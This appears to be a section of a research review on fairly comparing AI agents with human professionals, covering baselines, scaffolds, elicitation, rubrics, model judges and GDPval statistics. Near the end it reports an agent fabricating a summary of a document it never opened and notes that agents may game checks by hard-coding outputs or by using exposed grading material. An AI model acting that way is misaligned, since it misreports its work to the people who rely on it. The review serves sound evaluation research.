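Several of the review's recommendations reappear in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). Citing Wei and colleagues, they complain that companies' reports may place a model "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. They also advise testers to calculate in advance how many participants they need.

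To meet STREAM's minimum standard, a report with a human baseline must give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, and the time and resources available to them. For full credit, it must also explain how the testers recruited and motivated the participants, how long participants actually spent on a typical question, how uncertain their score is, and why the testers chose that statistic to summarize the results. The report must disclose any important difference between the human and AI tests, and anything about the recruitment that probably skewed the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group.

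STREAM was not written for everyday digital tasks, but if it were applied to them, the main text of LiveAgentBench would omit most of the minimum information it requires. *SciPredict* would do well on reporting participants' qualifications and how they were matched to questions. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could earn full credit for a detailed description of a poor baseline, such as one based on a small, unmotivated group of students.

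McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated human sample will produce too low a baseline and so overstate a model's danger. In a safety test, that error leads to extra caution. When a firm is deciding whether to hand its bookkeeping to an agent, the same error makes the agent look more ready than it is, and the firm bears the losses.

### When a full baseline costs too much

Measuring practitioners this way would be expensive. The 480 tasks in *APEX-Agents* take an estimated 1.82 hours each, so having five practitioners do each task would require about 4,400 hours of work. At $200 an hour, the rate in an invented report that McCaslin and colleagues use as an illustration, this would cost about $874,000 before bonuses and grading. A human score is also of little use once designers replace the test with a harder one, as Romero and colleagues point out.

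The objection applies much less to reporting. A tester who has already paid for human attempts can describe in a paragraph who made them. Not every task needs a human attempt, either, and Mercor's fresh experts redid only a fifth of the set. These tasks took 1.37 hours on average, so one attempt at each would cost about $26,000 at the same rate. If the tester picked the tasks at random, graded the attempts like the agents' work, and ran the comparison on those tasks alone, the attempts would give at least a rough completion rate for practitioners. One attempt per task would still show little about how much practitioners differ from each other.

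If human testing is impossible or would be uninformative, STREAM asks for the reason and for another point of comparison. A panel of experts can agree over several rounds on what score would be worrying or, in bookkeeping, acceptable. This costs little money, but it records what experts expect, and Barton's results with accountants suggest that professionals might set a score that they would not reach themselves. A developer can also compare a weaker model with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the reference may keep rising as models improve, so that each new model looks unremarkable beside the last.

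Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate from existing human results. They give the model questions from school assessments and reasoning tests, tell it who answered them and how many succeeded, and ask it to estimate the success rate for the world's population. To check the method, they had the model predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup, and with the best prompts the errors were low. However, this check covers only populations that took the tests. The method also needs human results as input, and while school mathematics has decades of them, few firms have recorded how often their accountants reconcile accounts correctly.

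## Giving agent and human comparable conditions

Even good accountants' results on a bank reconciliation depend on their software, the time they have and the help they may use. An agent's results likewise depend on its scaffold, tools and budget. Because a score reflects these conditions as well as ability, the tester has to match them for the agent and the humans, or at least disclose them.

The help human participants are allowed to use can by itself greatly change their performance. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A baseline described only as "humans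 with AI assistance" is therefore hard to interpret, because the next model could raise it sharply.

### The conditions on each side

| Condition | How a mismatch can arise | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The scaffold adds its own prompts to the brief that the accountant gets | Publish everything each side reads |
| Files | The agent can't open a scanned invoice that the accountant reads easily | Supply formats that both can use |
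| Web access | One side can look up a rule, or a later event | Give both the same access and log it |
| Applications | The accountant has Excel and the agent only a programming library | Give each side tools that can produce the required file |
| Time limit | An hour is long for an agent and short for a person new to the folder | Record the quality of the work at several points |
| Token budget | The agent runs out of tokens halfway, while the accountant has no such limit | Check whether a larger budget changes the score |
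| Attempts | The tester keeps the best of five runs but allows one human attempt | Use the same number of attempts and the same statistic |
| Feedback from the grader | The agent can resubmit until its score rises | Allow both sides the same number of looks at the score |
| Questions | Nobody can ask the finance manager what the note meant | Simulate the manager, or disclose that nobody could ask |

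Instructions are hard to match between agents and humans because an agent often receives two sets, one from the benchmark and one from the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, in which the two conflicted. Under the benchmark's instructions, agents had to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information. Under the scaffold's, they had to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models lost marks because they wrote an explanation instead of leaving the answer blank, whereas a human practitioner would ask which instruction to follow.

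Agents may also do worse when they have no one to talk to. In February, METR (2026) ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, on fully automated tasks. Many runs ended with a short report to a nonexistent user, including offers to do further work "if you want". METR's researcher suspected that the lack of dialogue put the model in a situation unlike those it was trained for. The same ban on questions can therefore hold agents and humans back by different amounts.

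Access to the grader matters most when scores are noisy. Suppose an agent tries 50 changes to a program, none of which makes any difference, and each speed measurement has a random error of about 0.5%. The fastest of the 50 will appear about 1.1% faster than the original. METR (2026) ran into this problem in July, when it let agents score their work as often as they liked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. METR then did at least 40 re-runs of every solution with a claimed improvement, and the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared.

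### Identical conditions or normal tools

METR generally gives its contractors and agents matching tools and instructions, and neither side knows the project beforehand. This works well for measuring how difficult a task is for a skilled newcomer. It is also the right arrangement for finding out why one side did better, since any difference in tools could also explain the result.

If a firm is deciding whether an accountant or an agent should close next month's books, testing both with identical tools can be unfair. An accountant who had to work from a command line would do badly for reasons irrelevant to the firm's decision, and so would an agent that had to click through Excel's menus by looking at screenshots. The firm learns more if the accountant uses their usual software and the agent runs in the product that the firm would buy. The job, the information about what the client needs,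 and the standard for success should still be the same.

This makes the result harder to explain. If the agent wins, the tester won't know whether the cause was the model, the scaffold or the accountant's old version of Excel. A firm can accept that, but a paper on what models can do should not draw conclusions about the model alone from such a test.

### Web access and hindsight

Agents and professionals both normally use the web, but live access can make the comparison unfair when a task is set in the past. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though those months were still ahead. A professional who did the task at the time had to forecast, while an agent tested in 2026 can look up what happened, which may make its report seem remarkably perceptive.

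Brand and Burnham consider this plausible but did not measure it. Even if hindsight turned a loss into a win on every one of these tasks, it would add only about five percentage points to an agent's headline score. The share of outdated tasks will grow, however, if OpenAI leaves the set unchanged. Old tasks can also become harder as web pages disappear, and Brand and Burnham found two public tasks whose sources were already unavailable.

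Even without internet access, an agent may have information about later events from its model's training. METR found signs of this when it started agents from an old record in the NanoGPT contest. For its main runs, it chose a record from March 2026, believing that the models' knowledge did not extend past that date. A drawback of using this later record was that contributors had already used AI to find some of the easy improvements.

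A tester could instead save a copy of the web from the task's date and use only models trained before then, or give the human the later information the agent has. It is simplest to remove the task. Hindsight can affect even the September reconciliation, because anyone who can see October's bank statement can check whether the missing $210 arrived.

### How the time limit picks the winner

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, showed early on how much a result can depend on the time allowed. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which METR compared experts' progress over eight hours with that of agents given different time budgets.

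Agents did better with small budgets, and the experts did better with large ones. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, the experts needed time to get familiar with a problem and achieved little in the first two hours, but then kept improving hour after hour. The agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops. The AtCoder contest described earlier followed a similar pattern.

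Those models date from 2024. In METR's later runs, presented in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of about 97% on the seven problems, compared with 62% for Opus 4.5. A run counts as a success once it reaches a set score, so these rates can't show whether an expert with more time would have gone further. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

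According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

METR's July study replaces the time limit with a budget in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount of money at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only when the budget is smaller than that. METR calculated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors to the NanoGPT contest and a model's estimates of other people's effort. The interviews suggest that a single record can take anywhere from 5 to 40 hours.

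The answer depends heavily on that estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Someone with $1,000 to spend should hire a person if they believe the first row and run an agent if they believe the second. METR's interviewees spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort, so the true horizons may be longer than its main estimate.

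The agents also had far more computing power than the humans. Each agent had continuous access to 32 high-end graphics processors, and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The human contributors mostly experimented on a single processor, and METR left their modest computing costs out of the comparison. A more economical scaffold would make the agents cheaper, but METR doubts that it would change the horizons much, because the agents stopped finding improvements. After careful checking, the best run had gained about 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study does not cover the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

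### What the scaffold and reasoning effort change

To separate the effect of a model from that of its scaffold, a tester has to vary one while holding the other fixed. Developers had rarely done this when Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used the same infrastructure to run nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. On some benchmarks, they also ran the same models in two scaffolds. The project took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

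Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually score higher than a general-purpose one. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce the results of published papers from their code, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. A tester who used either scaffold for every model, in order to treat them equally, would have favoured one company's models.

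In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer produced the same accuracy or a lower one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and for the Claude models the "high" setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so this result provides little evidence about the much longer reasoning that newer models can do.

The data company Snorkel AI has more recent figures on its leaderboard, from a test of how well agents extend a program through successive stages. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 29 of 196 stages at medium effort and 32 at extra-high effort, which cost nearly three times as much. The two runs used different versions of Codex, so the small gain may not come from the extra reasoning.

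In December 2025, the developers of the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard were surprised by how much a scaffold could affect results. They had tested Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, the scaffold they used for every model. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and the developers confirmed the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table converts the leaderboard's percentages into tasks solved out of 45, with one run per entry.

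| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 |
| Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 |

Opus 4.5 looks slightly worse than its predecessor with CORE-Agent, but with Claude Code it solves almost twice as many tasks as its predecessor, at little more than half the cost of its own CORE-Agent run. The developers don't know why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. The two agents are harder to compare in the middle rows, because the CORE-Agent results for the two Sonnet models used a high reasoning setting that the leaderboard does not list for the Claude Code runs. A difference of four tasks on a single run, as for Opus 4.1, could also be due to chance.

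METR's February comparison is good evidence against assuming that commercial coding products are better scaffolds. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in ReAct, a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's own scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

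METR's researcher was not very surprised, since people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes. The choice of product still matters on other tasks. In MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI reports that OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. An accountant deciding whether to trust Astra with a forecast would need to know which product their firm had bought.

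Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used data from the leaderboard to ask whether more tasks would solve the problem. They measured reliability, meaning how closely a ranking would stay the same under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models alone.

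Their mathematics shows why longer tests help so little. On a single benchmark with an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would be

reliability = M / (M + S/n).

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, S is the variance due to advantages that a model has only in particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If S is twice as large as M, the reliability of a test with two scaffolds cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks it contains. With eight scaffolds, the limit is 0.8. In the actual data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1. The reliability of the web navigation test would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

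The existing tests rank finished products well, so they are useful to a firm comparing products, but the same table is a poor guide to how the models themselves rank. Hardy and colleagues also found that reliable rankings don't guarantee reliable scores, which are needed to compare agents with accountants.

### When the test holds the agent back

Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. Too little elicitation makes an agent look less capable than it is. In a February 2026 analysis published by the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham suspected this had happened in two of the three benchmarks they reviewed.

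In the first evaluations for the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects, agents had one hour per project, while the freelancers had averaged 29 hours. Agents work faster than people, so an hour isn't absurd, but their computers also lacked most of the relevant software. One scaffold gave agents a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they used less capable substitutes. Another had agents work through typed commands and pass jobs such as video to specialised models. An agent that planned an advertisement perfectly could still lose because the video model garbled the text.

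The benchmark's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and considerably extended the time limit. With these changes, Opus 4.5 scored 4%, compared with the original best of 2.5%, a gain of three or four projects out of 240. Because the model had changed too, it is impossible to tell how much of this small gain came from the better set-up. But the low score suggests that the original agents could not have done most of the work even without the one-hour limit and the missing programs.

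*APEX-Agents* has roughly the opposite problem. Its scaffold offers the agent 79 tools for office tasks, from listing files to editing a document's footer, and lets the agent decide which to keep available. Many are wrappers around common Python libraries for Word and PowerPoint files. Brand and Burnham think models already know these libraries well and would do better using them directly than learning new commands for the same jobs. They expect a simple coding scaffold to score higher, but they did not test one, and Claude Code's mixed results elsewhere are a reason for caution.

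Technical faults can have a similar effect. In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway. An employer would count a crash as a failure only if the product caused it rather than the test.

### Typical use or the best attainable

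The amount of elicitation needed depends on whether the tester wants to measure what users ordinarily get or the best the model could do. OpenAI's GDPval is closer to ordinary use. It ran OpenAI's models with web search and a code interpreter, much as in ChatGPT, and ran Claude models through Anthropic's public website. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable, though they note that coding products might have scored higher and that OpenAI gave no details for Gemini or Grok.

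METR tries to get closer to a model's best performance. It first runs a new model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures, before running the separate test tasks. Keeping the sets separate matters because adjusting prompts after seeing the test results partly fits them to the test. Afterwards, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens. This approach suits assessments of dangerous capabilities because someone else may later find better settings that a less thorough evaluation missed.

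Testers also need to choose between measuring ordinary and best attainable performance for humans, and they seldom make this choice explicitly. Ordinary performance might mean one accountant at the end of a busy month. The best attainable might mean a specialist with a good checklist, plenty of time and a colleague to review the result. If testers spend weeks tuning an agent and then compare it with an accountant who first saw the files ten minutes ago, they are comparing the agent's best performance with less than the accountant's ordinary performance.

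A firm also has to pay for any tuning it copies from a test. Suppose an engineer needs 120 hours at $100 an hour to adapt an agent to month-end work. A company that closes its own books twelve times a year would pay $1,000 per closing in the first year, which could easily exceed what the agent saves. A bookkeeping company using the same set-up for a thousand clients would pay $1 per closing. The agent's best attainable score is therefore a reasonable guide for the bookkeeping company, while its score without tuning is a better guide for the single firm.

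## Judging the finished work

After an agent and an accountant have both completed their September reconciliations, a tester can judge the work by running a program that inspects the files, scoring each workbook against written criteria, having a language model do that scoring, or showing both workbooks to experienced accountants without saying who made which. These methods rely on different evidence, so they can lead to different judgments of the same two workbooks.

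### Checking the end state

An automatic check needs a known starting point and a definition of success. The tester saves a copy of the folder, lets the agent work, and then runs a script on the resulting files. For the reconciliation, the script might check that both balances in the workbook come to $51,360, that there is a proposed entry for the $40 bank fee, and that the original ledger export hasn't changed. This takes seconds, gives the same answer every time, and applies equally to an accountant who used formulas and an agent that used Python.

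The script checks only what its author thought to check. The careless agent from the earlier example, which typed in a $210 "adjustment", could also reach $51,360 on both sides and pass all of these checks. A stricter script could require an explanation for the $210, but it would have to recognise a correct explanation in any wording and any cell.

Designers can look for such blind spots by planting errors. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long desktop tasks that tests whether agents notice and repair earlier mistakes. The team changed intermediate values in each task, reran it, and looked at whether a later check failed or the final data differed. They kept a task if these signs revealed at least half of the planted errors. That is a low bar, but most designers don't report any such figure.

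In software, the usual automatic check is a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. In 2025, METR compared this check with holistic grading, in which a reviewer considers everything that would keep the work from being used. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the automatic tests about 38% of the time. On review, none of its changes was ready to merge without further work, because of missing tests, poor formatting or code that would be hard to maintain.

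The sample is small and the model is old, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about today's models. But the cause remains, because tests only check how a program runs, not whether the next programmer will be able to understand it.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, directly tests whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. Agents have clearly improved since METR's study, but the two results come from different tasks and graders, so they don't form a trend. A drawback of this test is that maintainers' tastes differ, and one project might accept a change that another would send back.

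### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a piece of work, often with weights. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, a grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

Here c is 1 if the work meets a criterion and 0 otherwise, and w is that criterion's weight. A run counts as a success only if it meets every criterion.

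Suppose the rubric for the reconciliation has five criteria of equal weight: the totals agree, the workbook lists the unpaid cheque, it lists the bank fee, it explains the late receipt, and the original files are unchanged. The careless workbook meets all of these except explaining the late receipt, so it scores 80%. If that criterion has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the score falls to 4/7, or 57%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the workbook fails with either weighting.

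The choice between partial credit and full completion matters just as much on real benchmarks. Hu and colleagues cite public leaderboards from September 2026, on which the best partial score for OSWorld 2.0, a set of long computer tasks, is 77.7% and the best completion rate is 44.3%. On Agents' Last Exam, the figures are 59.3% and 34.2%. Partial credit is informative if the client can see which part is missing. It overrates work like the careless workbook, where the faulty fifth looks finished.

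Rubrics also miss errors that the people who wrote them did not anticipate. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.5 was asked to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for sign-off. It never opened the document, but still wrote and sent a detailed summary with named collaborators and a deadline of 26 June. A rubric that checked only whether the colleague had received a summary and a request for sign-off would have given this full marks.

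A criterion can also prescribe too much. If a rubric says "in LibreOffice" and the agent produces an identical spreadsheet with a script, Hu and colleagues tell their grader to accept it. They do not accept every substitute, because the choice of application can change the outcome. One agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar but used the computer's local calendar instead, so nobody received an invitation.

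### Using a model as the judge

Checking every criterion by hand is slow, so many testers give the rubric to a language model. Hu and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. It assesses each criterion separately, using the task, the agent's messages and actions, tool outputs, and screenshots. It must cite specific evidence before answering "success" or "failure". A claim that appears only in the agent's final message doesn't count, and neither does a correct result that the agent later overwrote.

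The records a judge sees can affect the score. Hu and colleagues argue that judges who rely on screenshots underrate agents that work through typed commands, which leave few traces on the screen. As evidence, they cite GPT-5.5's score on MyPCBench, a set of personal-computer tasks, which rose from an official 45.1% to 85.0% with the team's fuller records.

These numbers are weak support for the argument, though it is plausible. A task counts toward the 85.0% if any of three runs succeeds. If the official figure of 45.1% is based on a single run per task, and runs are independent, three runs would give 1 − 0.549³, or about 83%, even without the better evidence. Runs of the same agent are not independent, so part of the gain probably comes from the better evidence. A fair test would rescore the same runs with and without the extra records.

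A model judge may also be biased towards its own work or that of related models. OpenAI's experimental grader for GDPval is based on GPT-5. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report in *GDPval* that it agreed less well with human experts when it assessed the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to prefer their own answers. Self-preference may not be the only cause, because strong models' work is also harder for people to grade. The grader also has no internet access, runs only Python and lacks some fonts. OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by it.

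### Testing the judge against people

To validate a model judge, a tester needs people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts to grade a sample of the same attempts. At least two people should grade part of the sample independently, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. The sample should include every kind of agent that the judge will grade, and the comparison should use the final verdict that goes into the published score.

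Hu and colleagues recruited ten graduate students in AI as annotators, and had a second person label 30% of the runs from three agents. They then compared human and model verdicts on 80 tasks. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: pass | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Humans: fail | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 65 | 80 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 75 of 80 tasks, or about 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that failed every task without looking would agree with the humans on 60 of the 80, or 75%. On the 43 tasks attempted by the weaker agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, such a judge would reach 88% agreement, because the humans passed only five of them.

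Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own overall pass rate. Here the humans pass 25% and the judge passes 18.75%. By chance, they would both pass a task 0.25 × 0.1875 = 4.7% of the time and both fail it 0.75 × 0.8125 = 60.9% of the time, for a total of 65.6%. So

kappa = (0.938 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.82.

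A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that marks everything as a fail would score 0. The actual judge scored 0.82, which is a good result.

The full table is worth printing because neither number shows the direction of the errors. In all five disagreements, the judge failed work that the humans had passed. It never passed work that they had failed, but it gave only 15 passes. Even if 18% of its passes were wrong in the long run, a sample of 15 would contain no wrong ones about one time in twenty.

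The judge's strictness also affected the stronger agent more. It lowered Qwen's success rate from 11.6% to 9.3% and EvoCUA-32B's from 40.5% to 29.7%, shrinking the gap between them from 29 points to 20. If this pattern continued with better agents, the judge would underrate them even more. Hu and colleagues did not validate the judge on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

Better judging may not be possible on some of this work. Human annotators agreed with each other on 89.2% of EvoCUA's runs in the double-labelled sample, with a kappa of 0.77. The judge's agreement with humans was also 89.2%, with the same kappa.

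### Side-by-side comparison: GDPval

It is hard to list in advance everything that makes a slide deck or a sales plan good. A tester can instead show experts two finished pieces and ask which better fulfils the request. GDPval is the best-known example of this method, and its results are among those most often quoted as evidence that AI matches professionals.

OpenAI chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within those sectors, it picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its listed tasks, weighted by importance and similar ratings, as work that can be done on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to film editors and property managers, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The full set has 30 tasks for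 each occupation, or 1,320. OpenAI published five per occupation, and the reported scores come from these 220 tasks.

Professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) wrote the tasks, based on work they had done. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average, and the writers revised it until it passed.

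This process gives the humans some advantages. The person who wrote the request knew exactly what it meant, and nobody reviewed the agents' work before grading. The comparison is also limited because each task has just one human deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. But all nine comparisons on a task are against the same professional's work, so adding graders would not show how a second professional would have done.

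The graders came from the relevant occupation and saw the deliverables without labels. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style or content. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who recognised AI work could have judged it more harshly or more leniently, and the paper does not measure which. Brand and Burnham add that OpenAI has said little about how it got graders to judge as a paying client would rather than by surface polish.

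Appearance affected the experts' judgments. Before OpenAI adjusted its prompt, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained black squares. A new prompt told the model to check its work, mostly by rendering each page and looking at it. This removed the squares and raised the rate at which experts preferred the model's work by five percentage points. Clients would also prefer a legible PDF, but a gain of this kind doesn't show whether the figures inside are right.

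### Agreement and ties

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0. They define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores, so two graders half agree when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

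This measure also needs a correction for chance. If two graders each chose at random, picking the model 40% of the time, the human 40%, and a tie 20%, they would reach 52% agreement. An agreement of 71% is therefore only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The paper reports no chance-corrected figure, on the grounds that the standard statistics suit its three-step scores less well, although weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores like these. Experts seem to share only a loose standard, so one expert's verdict on one deliverable is weak evidence.

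Ties also affect the headline. Brand and Burnham give the breakdown for two versions of GPT-5.2, from which the last two rows follow:

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 60% | 50% |
| Ties | 14% | 21% |
| Wins or ties | 74% | 71% |
| Wins plus half the ties | 67% | 60.5% |
| Wins, leaving ties out | 70% | 63% |

The two versions are 3 points apart on the headline measure and 10 points apart on wins. Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins or ties, because on some tasks the human's work leaves so little room for improvement that a tie is the best anyone could do. That is reasonable, but when there are ties, two equally good workers each score above 50% on this measure. If two equally good accountants tie 20% of the time, each wins 40% of comparisons and is "at least as good" in 60%. An agent that scored 55% with that many ties would win 35% of comparisons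 and lose 45%.

### The original results and the latest

In the original test, published in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied on 47.6% of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as just over half, then corrected it to just under half in a later version of the paper. Claude did best on presentation, such as page and slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on following instructions.

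Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The announcement does not separate wins from ties, but even if a third of all comparisons had been ties, a model that matched the humans would have scored about 67%, so GPT-5.5 was well ahead of the human deliverables on these tasks.

OpenAI's announcements have since moved away from that comparison. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares deliverables on the 220 public tasks, and the company converts their choices into chess-style ratings. According to Brand and Burnham, the version available in February used a model as judge and did not include the human deliverables.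 The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that the announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a rating of 1,748 in July and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. On the usual chess scale, a lead of that size means winning about 81% of comparisons. Sol is probably further ahead of professionals than GPT-5.5 was, but we can't tell from the ratings by how much, because they rank models only against one another and may depend on different qualities than human experts' judgments do. The 84.9% from April is still the latest score against people that OpenAI has highlighted in these announcements.

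### Why a high win rate allows errors

A comparison shows which of two deliverables is better, but both can be wrong. If the agent's workbook misstates the bank fee and the accountant's omits the late receipt, the grader still has to choose one or declare a tie, and the agent may win with work that no controller should sign.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad each GPT-5 deliverable was that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

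As an illustration, if those shares held for an agent that loses 15% of its comparisons, then out of 1,000 deliverables, 150 would lose, about 44 would be unfit for use, and four or five would be catastrophic. The shares come from GPT-5's losses, and a newer agent's losses may be milder. The estimate also leaves out any serious errors in the 850 deliverables that won or tied, because only losses were rated for severity.

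In their written reasons, the graders cited factual errors in only 2% to 3% of the samples from the four leading models. This count leaves out errors that they missed or did not give as a reason for their choice, and an expert comparing two long reports in an hour or so will not recalculate every figure. Judging work against a fixed standard is a different test from comparing it with one professional's work. For example, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from the organisation's own research.

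### False passes

A false pass is an attempt that the grader counts as a success even though the agent didn't do the work properly. Incomplete tests are a common cause. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that developers had screened for quality, had too few tests to catch some wrong repairs. An agent can pass in this way without cheating, simply by making a mistake that the tests don't check for.

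An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing, as on τ-bench's impossible airline tasks. Before publishing a benchmark, designers can easily find such tasks by running an agent that submits an empty answer. Any task it passes needs another criterion, such as whether the agent explains to the customer why the change is impossible.

Contamination can also distort results. It occurs when a model has seen the test's tasks or answers in training or can find them during the test. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. This was hard to avoid because the solutions came from public projects. Web access creates the same risk during a test. The Remote Labor Index blocks websites where the original freelancers' work appears, but Brand and Burnham warn that archives and other sites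 may hold copies.

GDPval has a milder form of this problem. The requests and reference files for its 220 scored tasks have been public since 2025, so any developer could use them to prepare a model. Nobody has shown that this explains the rise in scores, and the human deliverables are harder to copy than a line of code. Still, a score on the 1,100 unpublished tasks would be more convincing.

Finally, an agent may try to pass the check without doing the task. It might write a program that gives the right output only for the tested cases, or use grading material that the designers left unprotected. Zhu and colleagues found that unprotected grading material in a benchmark of freelance software jobs would have let an agent get a perfect score without solving any tasks.

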